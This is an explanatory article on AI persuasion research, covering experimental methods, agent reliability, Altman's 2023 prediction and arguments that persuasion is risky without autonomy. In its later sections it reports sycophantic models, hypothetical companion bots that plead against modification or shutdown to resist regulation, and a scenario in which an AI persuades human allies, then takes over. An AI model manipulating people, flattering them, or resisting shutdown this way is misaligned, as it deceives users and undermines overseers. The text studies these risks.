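# Persuasive power in language models that are otherwise unreliable agents

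## What persuasion experiments measure, and what makes an agent unreliable

Language models are the computer programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In controlled experiments, they have matched and sometimes beaten people at changing opinions. The same models have been less dependable on long tasks they carry out alone, though this has improved quickly. Some researchers therefore worry that a model could do serious harm through persuasion long before it could do much harm by acting on its own. Others reply that mass persuasion campaigns rarely achieve much, whoever runs them. Both sides rely on measurements that are easy to misread.

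### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It includes both a doctor's explanation of a vaccine and a swindler's story about a fake inheritance. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. A rational persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator exploits biases or misrepresents information to get around that scrutiny. In their view, manipulation always harms a person by undermining their reasoning, even when it fails. It does further harm only if it works and the change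 goes against the person's interests.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with some ordinary example. For example, nagging and peer pressure happen openly and need not involve trickery, yet most people would call them manipulative.

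The hard case for AI is an argument that is accurate but one-sided. Suppose a town wants to close a street to cars, and a chatbot truthfully tells a resident that when a similar street closed, shop takings fell, delivery vans had to take a longer route, and residents complained. It leaves out that road injuries there halved. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists this as cherry-picking, a form of political bias. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how models distort facts in pursuit of a goal, draws on psychological research into "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. But lawyers and campaigners argue this way every day, and few people call all of them manipulators. Whether this is manipulation seems to depend largely on what the resident takes the chatbot to be. A resident who knows it is an advocate can look for the other side's arguments,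 which they would have no reason to do if they thought it was a neutral adviser.

Experimenters often have the model conceal its aim. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, the model was told to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A change of opinion after such a chat could come from good reasons, a slanted selection of information, or both, and the size of the change doesn't show which. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of changed beliefs "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics in the conversations separately.

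### A standard survey experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with a total of 76,977 British adults, which followed a typical procedure. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant read statements expressing a political opinion and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to talk with a persuasive model or to join a control group. The model argued for a fixed position over two to ten turns, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people assigned to the persuasive model minus the average final rating in the control group.

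A before-and-after comparison needs a control group because people's answers can drift when they answer the same question twice or think harder about it the second time. The control group shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study with 1,500 participants, the three groups started with average attitudes of 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3, about as close as you would expect by chance.

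Control groups do different things in different studies. Some research teams have them chat through the same interface about a subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted about travel. Half the topics in that study concerned people's dealings with chatbots, so merely talking to one might have shifted opinions. Akbulut and colleagues instead had their control group read information cards that also favoured one side. They therefore measured what the model adds beyond the effect of the cards, which should be smaller than the same model's effect measured against a chat about something like travel.

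### One effect, three numbers

Researchers report the result in at least three units, and an invented example shows how much these can diverge. The example has three policies, with 1,000 people in each group. In every control group the answers fall into four equal blocks, and an answer above 50 counts as support for the policy. The conversation raises everyone's answer by exactly 8 points.

| Invented policy | Control answers | Answers after persuasion | Effect in scale points | Effect in standard deviations | Share in support |
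|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free buses | 15, 45, 55, 85 | 23, 53, 63, 93 | 8 | 0.32 | 50% → 75% |
| Sugar tax | 19, 33, 67, 81 | 27, 41, 75, 89 | 8 | 0.32 | 50% → 50% |
| Later school day | 22, 46, 54, 78 | 30, 54, 62, 86 | 8 | 0.40 | 50% → 75% |

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. It is 25 for the first two policies, close to the spread in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, and 20 for the third. Dividing the shift of 8 by the standard deviation gives 0.32 for the first two policies and 0.40 for the school day, so the effect looks a quarter larger on the school day even though people moved no further. The share in support also depends on how many people were just below the line. A quarter of the sample was just below it on free buses, but nobody was on the sugar tax, so the same shift produced no new supporters of the tax.

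An effect of 8 points is a change on the agreement scale, and it does not mean that 8 people in 100 changed sides. Readers can easily confuse the two because of how papers word their results. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, report effects in "percentage points" of the agreement scale, while pollsters use the same term for shares of people.

Results from real studies also depend on how persuasion is measured. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that American states charge their own residents. The chatbot moved people by 0.363 points on an index of three questions, each with a five-point scale. That is about 9 per cent of the distance from one end of the index to the other, equivalent to about nine points on a 0 to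 100 scale. On the tuition question alone, the share in support rose by about 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the choice of measure even affected the finding, because there was no detectable difference between chatbots and campaign advertisements in the share of people won over, but the advertisements came out slightly ahead on the five-point scale.

To combine studies, reviewers first have to convert the results into standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) did this for seven studies whose measures included five-point scales, a 101-point scale and a yes-or-no answer. Results converted to the same unit can still measure changes in different things, such as opinions, intentions or actions.

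### Why a persuasive-sounding message may not persuade

Two of the twelve estimates in that review measured how effective readers judged a message to be, rather than their opinions or behaviour. Such ratings are easy to collect, but a reader can admire an argument for something they already believed, or admire one without being convinced by it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a message may score well on perceived persuasiveness without changing the reader's position.

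Average ratings can favor the less persuasive of two messages even if, as defenders of ratings point out, people who rate a message highly also tend to be the people it moves. For example, message A could have an average rating of 70 and shift opinions by 3 points, while message B has an average rating of 65 and shifts them by 6. Among the readers of each message, those who gave higher ratings may well have moved further, but anyone who chose the message with the higher average rating would still have chosen the less persuasive one.

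Experience does not seem to make people better at predicting which messages persuade. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, and several coauthors asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than the laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* adds that neither group did much better than chance. Chen and colleagues therefore criticize OpenAI for rating the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly on how persuasive raters found its messages. Measuring whether a message persuades requires comparing people's later attitudes with those of a control group.

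### Survey experiments and field experiments

Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to take part, are paid, and see the message because the study shows it to them. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets a leaflet, an advertisement or an invitation to chat in the course of ordinary life, and those people are free to ignore it. Researchers then usually average the result over everyone they chose, including those who never looked. If one person in ten reads a message that moves its readers by 8 points, the average effect is 0.8 points. The 8 points measure the message's effect on people who read it, while the 0.8 points measure the effect of sending it out. Political scientists therefore treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps.

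Smaller effects also take more participants to detect. Measuring an effect one tenth the size equally well takes roughly a hundred times as many, which is one reason survey experiments dominate research on AI persuasion.

Nobody knows how much of the persuasion measured in a survey would persist outside it. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of their videos' effect would remain if people saw them as YouTube advertisements they could not skip. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent. These are guesses about viewers who have to let the video play, whereas a chatbot needs someone willing to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants could have stopped after two turns without losing pay and mostly carried on, which suggests some real interest, but they also say it is unclear whether people would keep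 up such demanding conversations outside a study.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The model learns facts, styles and arguments this way, but at this stage it only continues whatever text it gets.

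Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate selected examples. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations as the examples.

A reward model is a second model that scores a chatbot's replies. Developers often use these scores to train the chatbot to write higher-scoring replies. Hackenburg and colleagues used a simpler method, selecting replies by their scores. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted shift.

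### Agents, and what they can do dependably

A persuasion experiment averages results over thousands of short conversations, so a model can fail to persuade most people and still show a clear effect. Agents have less room for failure. An agent is a model that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and with little human direction. Developers connect the model to software called a scaffold, which lets it run commands or open web pages and feeds the results back to it. Autonomy is the ability to complete a long task without a person steering or correcting the model.

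Long tasks are hard because errors can accumulate. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and nobody repairs the errors, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organization that tests AI models, similarly observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

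Reliability means succeeding dependably, so one good result does not establish it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates reliability from capability by running an agent several times on every task. It measures capability by the average success rate over all runs, and reliability by the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. Two agents can both succeed in half of all runs and still differ in reliability. If the first always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, it scores 50 per cent on reliability over five runs. If the second has an even chance on every task, it will succeed in all five runs on only about 3 per cent of them. An employer could use the first agent for the tasks it solves, but would need to check the second agent's work every time.

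Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define reliability more broadly, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. Besides consistency from run to run, they include robustness (whether performance holds up when a tool fails or someone rewords the instructions), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). They tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, though newer models have come out since.

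The best-known measure of agents is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter.

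A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may also be far from even. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

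The figures are also less exact than they look. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under two hours to more than twenty. The tasks come mostly from software and research, and horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

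For anyone who wants to delegate work to a model, though, the 50 per cent success rate is the larger problem. The same METR researcher says that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. Measuring a horizon at 99 per cent would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, according to that January 2026 assessment, whereas METR's original study had about 170 tasks in total.

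## The 2023 prediction that superhuman persuasion would come first

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this could have "very strange outcomes". The post had 4.52 million views by November 2026, when *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduced it. The researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Beth Barnes had already written essays about the idea, but Altman's version is probably the best known.

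Altman had been raising the subject for months. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked him about research that used language models to predict survey answers, and whether campaigns could use such predictions to tune their messages. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern" and said the broader problem was models that manipulate and persuade people one-to-one. He expected people to adapt, as they had when Photoshop appeared, though he thought the effect would be much stronger. VOA reported that he also suggested the government might require a licence for models that can persuade or manipulate a person's beliefs. In an August post that Futurism quoted, he said he was nervous about "personalized 1:1 persuasion" in elections, "at least until everyone gets used to it".

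In October he left out both the elections and the reassurance. A day after the post, OpenAI announced a team to prepare for catastrophic risks. The announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, lists "individualized persuasion" first among the risks, separate from a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. OpenAI also ran a contest for ideas about how people might misuse its models, and roughly 70 per cent of entrants stressed persuasion. None of the nine winning titles that OpenAI listed was mainly about persuasion, but the judges gave credit for uniqueness, which would have counted against a popular theme.

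When Fox News asked commentators about the post a week later, they disagreed, partly because they had different ideas of what superhuman persuasion would be. Christopher Alexander, an analytics executive, expected AI to get very good at learning which messages work and when, but denied that it would find a hidden code that turns people into "mindless zombies". Aiden Buzzetti, who runs a political group, said a persuasive AI would be like a rhetorically gifted human, which he didn't consider superhuman. Phil Siegel, the founder of a disaster-preparedness centre, thought some AI was "already at that point", meaning it could convince people of false conclusions, as human experts sometimes do.

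Altman was less sure about the effects than the post might suggest. Two weeks later, he told a conference that nobody knew how big an impact personalized persuasion would have (Deschamps, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises concerns about AI's effect on future elections*).

### Three claims in one sentence

Altman's sentence makes three claims, any of which could be right while the others are wrong: AI persuasion will come before general intelligence, it will be superhuman, and it may lead to "very strange outcomes".

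Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence is partly true by definition. If superhuman general intelligence means beating people at every kind of thinking, it includes beating them at persuasion, so superhuman persuasion cannot come later. The same is true of chess. The more informative part of the prediction is that persuasion would come "well before" general intelligence. Evidence that the two arrived close together would refute this, but Altman gave no dates and didn't say how long the gap would be.

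Altman also compared persuasion with general intelligence, which is different from autonomy. An agent might carry out month-long software projects unaided and still fall short of people in other ways. Tadepalli describes a version of the fear that concerns autonomy, in which an AI that can't yet act in the world on its own convinces humans to act for it. Progress in agents is directly relevant to that version of the fear but only loosely relevant to Altman's prediction.

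The claim about consequences is too vague to be proved wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (December 2025) declared that 2025 had proved Altman right, and took the "strange outcomes" to be the delusions and deaths of some chatbot users. These cases are serious, but they mostly involve vulnerable people in long, intimate conversations with a chatbot, often one that kept agreeing with them. They don't show that the chatbot was more persuasive than a person would have been. The article itself concludes that a chatbot's social presence is enough to make it dangerous.

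### What "superhuman" could mean

The claim about level can be tested, but the test depends on what "superhuman" means. There are at least four possibilities.

| Reading of "superhuman" | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average person | The model has a larger persuasive effect than randomly chosen people who argue the same positions | Ordinary people do as well or better |
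| Better than the best experts | The model beats top persuaders who can prepare, want to win and use their usual methods | Some experts reliably match or beat it |
| Better than any human could be | The model keeps its lead when experts get the same facts, time and writing speed | The lead disappears once people have that help |
| Able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything | Most people give up firm beliefs or act against their own interests, whatever position the experimenter picks | Most people hold firm |

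Beating the average person is a low bar. About half of all people clear it, and nobody would call a fairly good salesman superhuman.

It is harder to establish that models beat the best human persuaders, because persuasion has no tournaments or ratings like those in chess to identify who the best are. Champion debaters practise winning over judges, and canvassers are used to talking to people on their doorsteps. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared both groups with models in text conversations and found that the models were more persuasive. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sets a higher standard for peak human persuasion, with examples such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk. Survey experiments are unlikely to recruit anyone like that, and a text chat would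 take away much of what made them effective.

No experiment can fully confirm that a model is more persuasive than any human could be, since that would mean comparing it with people who have never existed. Researchers can still study why it outperforms the people it is tested against. According to Linch, debaters in the 2026 study matched the models once the debaters had coaching and the models had to keep their messages as short as the debaters' own. Part of the models' advantage therefore seems to come from writing a lot very quickly. That is superhuman in a sense, because no human can do it unaided, but it doesn't require a deeper understanding of how minds work.

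Alexander was rejecting the reading of superhuman persuasion as the ability to persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and the experiments come nowhere near showing that ability. Tadepalli puts the models' lead over the experts at about 5 points, and with a lead of that size, nearly everyone could still have stayed on the same side of the issue. An experiment on harmless but firmly held beliefs could show that models lack this ability. Showing that they have it would be harder, because researchers can't ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves.

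Much of the disagreement in 2026 comes from these differences. Tadepalli calls the leading models superhuman "on paper". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*). Linch draws on much the same experiments but guesses that AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include mass propaganda, building relationships and inventing ideologies, and gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world. Tadepalli agrees that this effect seems small, so the two disagree less than their labels suggest.

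Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that a system had a "High" persuasion risk before safety measures, in Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*. The estimate was 40 per cent when only eight people had forecast. The outcome depended on how OpenAI graded its own models, so it would have been weak evidence of which reading of the prediction had come true.

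### Why persuasion might come first

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the case for Altman's order within days, in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023). He observed that people reliably say a superhuman persuader would fail on them, although humans persuade one another all the time. He argued that persuasion is a skill like any other, and that the founders of cults and religions show how far it can go. A machine should be able to at least match them, and unlike them it could talk to huge numbers of people at once, test its messages and learn from the results. He saw no reason this would need superhuman intelligence.

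Mowshowitz also thought that developers were unintentionally training models to persuade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, the developer rewards a model for replies that people rate highly, and learning to win approval partly involves learning to persuade. Earlier that year, Burtell and Woodside had pointed out in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that systems may persuade people even if nobody explicitly designed them to.

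Another argument is that a model able to adopt whichever manner suits the listener would be more persuasive than any single human, even if it used only techniques humans had used before. Different people are persuaded by different speakers, and someone who is unmoved by a preacher may trust a doctor or a funny colleague.

These arguments support some readings of the prediction better than others. Famous persuaders show that their level of persuasion is possible, but not that much higher levels are. Even they failed with most people who heard them. People can also approve of what they hear without changing their minds. Mowshowitz's newsletter covered Anthropic research in which models trained on human ratings told people what they wanted to hear, which doesn't require changing anyone's opinion.

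Some people doubted the prediction from the start. Connor Leahy, who led the AI company Conjecture, thought the gap between superhuman persuasion and general intelligence could be short, according to Mowshowitz. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to bet against the predictions under discussion if someone could make them precise enough. In *Is the CEO of OpenAI right to be worried*, about Altman's August post, Mark Pack argued that past campaigns offer plenty of clues about personalized persuasion. His main example was Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that became notorious for targeting voters by personality, though sober analysts doubt that it was effective.

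A reader's comment on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect the opposite order. Persuading others has probably helped people reproduce for a very long time, so evolution may have made humans unusually good at it, whereas mathematics had no such history. Machines should therefore overtake people in mathematics and programming, where a computer can also check the answers, long before they do in persuasion. The guess has held up well for mathematics, since Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis. The reader was less confident about persuasion, because models could already write good legal arguments and convincing forum comments. The evolutionary argument also seems stronger for persuasion that relies on physical presence and status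 than for typed conversations about policy, which our ancestors never had.

### Persuasion that nobody intends

By 2025, Altman was worried about a danger that required no superhuman skill. That October, he told the economist Tyler Cowen on stage, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that models might "accidentally take over the world". He found this scarier than a bad person using AI or an AI deliberately seizing power, the dangers he said most people who think about AI risk imagine. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from it, he said, the model could subtly convince everyone of something without intending to. Altman distinguished this from chatbot-related psychosis, which he called "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a similar point at the 2023 Senate hearing,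 where he warned that systems might manipulate people unintentionally and that they might not notice.

Cowen was less worried. As a professor, he said, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". Altman replied: "I hope you're right."

Cowen's experience is good evidence about deliberate attempts to change minds, but Altman was describing a small effect on a very large number of people. Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of 800 million users by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. The total shift would be ten times that of a campaign that moves a million people by 8 points. But if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need roughly a million people in each group to detect the chatbot's effect reliably.

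However, the scenario requires the pushes to go in the same direction. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its users would nudge them in different directions, and much of the movement would cancel out in the average. To confirm Altman's fear, researchers would have to find that people randomly assigned to use one model for months had drifted towards the same view.

### How others restated the fear in 2026

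In 2026 several prominent warnings no longer included the idea that persuasion would come first. Elon Musk wrote on X in October that many people, possibly including himself, would get "one-shotted", or overwhelmed at once, by "super persuasive super intelligences". He attributed this persuasive power to systems that are already superintelligent.

Altman made a similar change. In September he named two ways that AI could go very badly (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Humans could lose control of it, or it could concentrate power, for example if one person or company used an "extraordinarily powerful AI" to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". This persuasion would be deliberate, unlike the kind he had described to Cowen, and it would arrive with very powerful AI rather than before it. On 30 November, according to Landymore, he called for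 limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which would limit intelligence in general.

*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* shares the older concern about AI persuasion but argues that a smaller advantage over humans would be enough. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took control of countries with human abilities, it argues, so a slightly more persuasive AI could do the same through human allies. It could back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. A friend of the author objected that societies adapt and push back, whereas software can be secure one minute and hacked the next. The historical examples also leave out the many people who wanted such power and never got it. The author accepts that most such people fail and says this is why the AI would back so many.

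Another reader asked what such an AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to run everything. One person replied that it would convince people that AI was safe, speed up the development of robots that could replace them, and only then take over.

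## The case that persuasion is dangerous without autonomy

A model's unreliability as an agent may not matter much if it can persuade people to act for it. Three texts make most of this argument. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo asked whether AI could take over without being a general intelligence or an agent. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, and Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) applied similar reasoning to chatbots already in use. The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought a version of the argument to a wider audience that year in The Economist. His essay, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, contrasts the old fear of machines that use physical force with a threat that comes through language.

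### What the authors feared

Kokotajlo's examples of persuasion tools include software that tests which messages work, news feeds, chatbots and a "coach" that reads a conversation and suggests what to say next. None needs goals of its own, because governments, advertisers and ideological movements supply them. Kokotajlo expected movements to use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. This would probably lead to fewer and stronger ideologies, and a society less able to notice and solve its problems, including the problem of controlling AI. He expected the tools and the defences against them to improve gradually, and did not expect people to go mad en masse. But he thought small gains could still matter a great deal, such as a coach that made requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed. He gave a 5 per cent chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, the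 problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Barnes argued that persuading someone over minutes or hours takes only short-term planning, so AI might be able to do it several years before it can plan strategically over months. She described three systems and estimated the chance that each would be technically possible at least a year before such strategic planning, given about $100 million of dedicated effort.

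| System | What it does to about half of the people who use it | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly persuasive avatar | They know it may be lying, yet for the next few days they trust it more than other sources | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have a bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They ask its advice on questions where they can't check the answer, and let it filter their news | 30% |

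She called these numbers "very made-up", and guessed that persuasion, as a problem separate from alignment, was perhaps a tenth as large. She also came to think that her essay focused too much on which would come first. The bigger danger, she thought, might be that AI systems do what people ask, but persuasive systems have distorted people's thinking about what to ask for.

Burtell and Woodside give an example of unintended persuasion. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and he went public after a supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave. LaMDA had only produced text, and Lemoine chose to act on it. One engineer's reaction is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a chatbot can set off a chain of events without planning any of it.

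The general argument has four premises. People have the hands, money and authority that a model lacks. A person persuaded by the model acts in its place. A model can recover in conversation from mistakes that would stop an agent. And models are cheap to copy.

### People have the power that a model lacks

A model can talk to people who hold office and vote, even though it can do neither itself. But the most powerful people are also the hardest to persuade. They have advisers and rivals, and many of their decisions need other people's agreement. Barnes suggests more generally that evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what we do in a short conversation, because our ancestors lost out when they fell for manipulation.

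She answers that people can get to know an AI over time. If they come to trust it and return before the effect wears off, it doesn't have to change a belief permanently in one sitting. Friends and partners probably influence us far more than campaign messages do, partly because we spend so much time with them. A human campaign can't give every voter that much attention, but an AI companion or assistant could.

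The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that intelligence brings power so easily. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they separate intelligence from control over the environment and expect no meaningful AI superiority in mass persuasion. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, points out that powerful people get the intelligence they need by hiring physicists, and argues that computers can hire people too. But an AI that hires staff already has money and a goal, so this argument applies better to agents than to a model that only talks. The premise seems most plausible for ordinary people's small powers, such as voting, donating or sharing a message, and less plausible for the powers of a minister or a general.

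### A persuaded person does the acting

People whom a model persuades to help bring skill as well as labor. A model that would lose track halfway through organizing a rally might still convince someone who has organized ten to do it. That person knows whom to call, notices when the hall is double-booked, and fixes the problem without further instructions.

The people being persuaded also have ideas of their own. Burtell and Woodside recall that Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, and mostly got readers to demand safer food. A persuader that can't steer what happens next may therefore get a result quite different from the intended one. People also profess many beliefs that they hardly act on. Barnes suggests that some of the strangest are mainly a way to show loyalty to a group, which probably makes them easier to change but less consequential. But she argues that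 when many people profess a belief for show, it becomes more likely that a few will take it seriously.

I would be a mistake to treat these objections as equally damaging to every version of the argument.

Sinclair's experience is strong evidence against a takeover, which requires thousands of people to do roughly what the persuader wants. It is much less reassuring about damage, because people acting on a false belief can do a lot of harm that nobody planned.

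### Conversation tolerates mistakes

Suppose a model persuades only one person in fifty to sign a petition. After 10,000 conversations it has collected 200 signatures, and the 9,800 failures have done it almost no harm. Within a conversation, the model can also try another argument if the first one fails. By contrast, an agent that finished only one assignment in fifty would be close to useless to an employer, and an early error in an assignment can ruin all the work that follows.

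Factual mistakes may not make a model much less persuasive either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The conversations were about public policy and had a median length of 14 minutes, and participants lost nothing by believing something false. Someone who uses a model for months has more chances to notice its mistakes and more reason to care about them.

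The comparison with agents is also not clear-cut. An agent can retry easily too, if its failures do no damage and it can tell when it has succeeded. And some conversations allow no second attempt. If a model tells a minister an obvious lie, it may lose the minister's trust for good, and the minister may warn others. The important factor is how much a failure sets the model back, which tends to be little when it is talking to thousands of strangers and a lot when it needs one particular person.

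### Copies are cheap

A persuasive person takes years to train and can hold only so many conversations a day. Burtell and Woodside note that AI systems don't tire or lose patience. In 2023 they estimated that anyone could run an open model the size of GPT-3 on rented hardware for under $20 an hour. Unlike stolen uranium, a model's stolen weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be copied across the internet. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz describes the resulting concern that governments and firms could manipulate beliefs at virtually no cost, but adds that the consequences are difficult to foresee because there is no complete theory of why persuasion is hard for people.

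Running more copies of a model doesn't create more people to persuade. People have limited time to listen, platforms can demand proof of identity, and a rival can run just as many copies for the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues mention several of these limits and say that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

Kokotajlo expected larger movements to have more of the copies, because they have more money and data, and the tools improve with use. Copies of one model may also all be biased in the same direction, whereas the opinions and mistakes of human canvassers partly cancel out. Altman's scenario of a whole world talking to a single model is an example. Burtell and Woodside warn that if machines came to hold most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs could become closely correlated with the machines' beliefs.

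### Operators and suppliers

The most direct way for a persuasive model to cause harm is through an operator, such as a campaign, company or government that deploys it to persuade others. The operator chooses the goal and the audience and arranges access to that audience, so the model only has to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could strengthen those who already have the most resources by letting them replace professional persuaders in text-based campaigns. But they also say cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete. Burtell and Woodside add that rules could shift the balance in unintended ways, for instance if a government barred companies from using persuasive AI and more of the power passed to states and criminals.

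A reader of *Risks from AI persuasion* thought Barnes relied too much on exotic AI companions. The reader instead imagined one censor with AI tools doing work that used to take hundreds or thousands of people, and propaganda becoming twice as effective. In this scenario, ideologies with the best tools spread and harden even though nobody falls in love with a chatbot. The figures are hypothetical, and how worrying the scenario is depends on how effective propaganda already was.

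The company that supplies and controls a model could have power even if everyone had equal access to the model. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that suppliers can tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If both campaigns in a referendum paid for the same model, it might argue for Yes as well as it can and move listeners by 8 points, but hedge when arguing for No and move them by only 5. The supplier would then be giving Yes a 3-point advantage in each conversation, which neither campaign controls.

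Suppliers can't avoid such choices altogether. A company that stops its model from arguing for racial discrimination has made one, and most people would approve. The No campaign could also detect the hedging by asking the model to argue both sides, and then switch to a competitor. Ordinary users have less protection because they rarely run such tests and, as Barnes expected, may find it inconvenient to leave an assistant that holds all their information. Switching also offers less protection if the main suppliers make similar choices.

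Suppliers also have their own interests. In her pessimistic scenario, Barnes imagines companies fighting regulation through their companion bots, whose users feel sorry for a companion that is "afraid" of modification or shutdown. One reader tested a version of this by asking GPT-3 five times about an invented bill to limit persuasion by chatbots. Two responses supported the bill, two opposed it and one was confused. The responses didn't consistently oppose regulation, but the reader worried that later training might reward pleas that drew more sympathy, even if no company asked for them.

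### Users and officials

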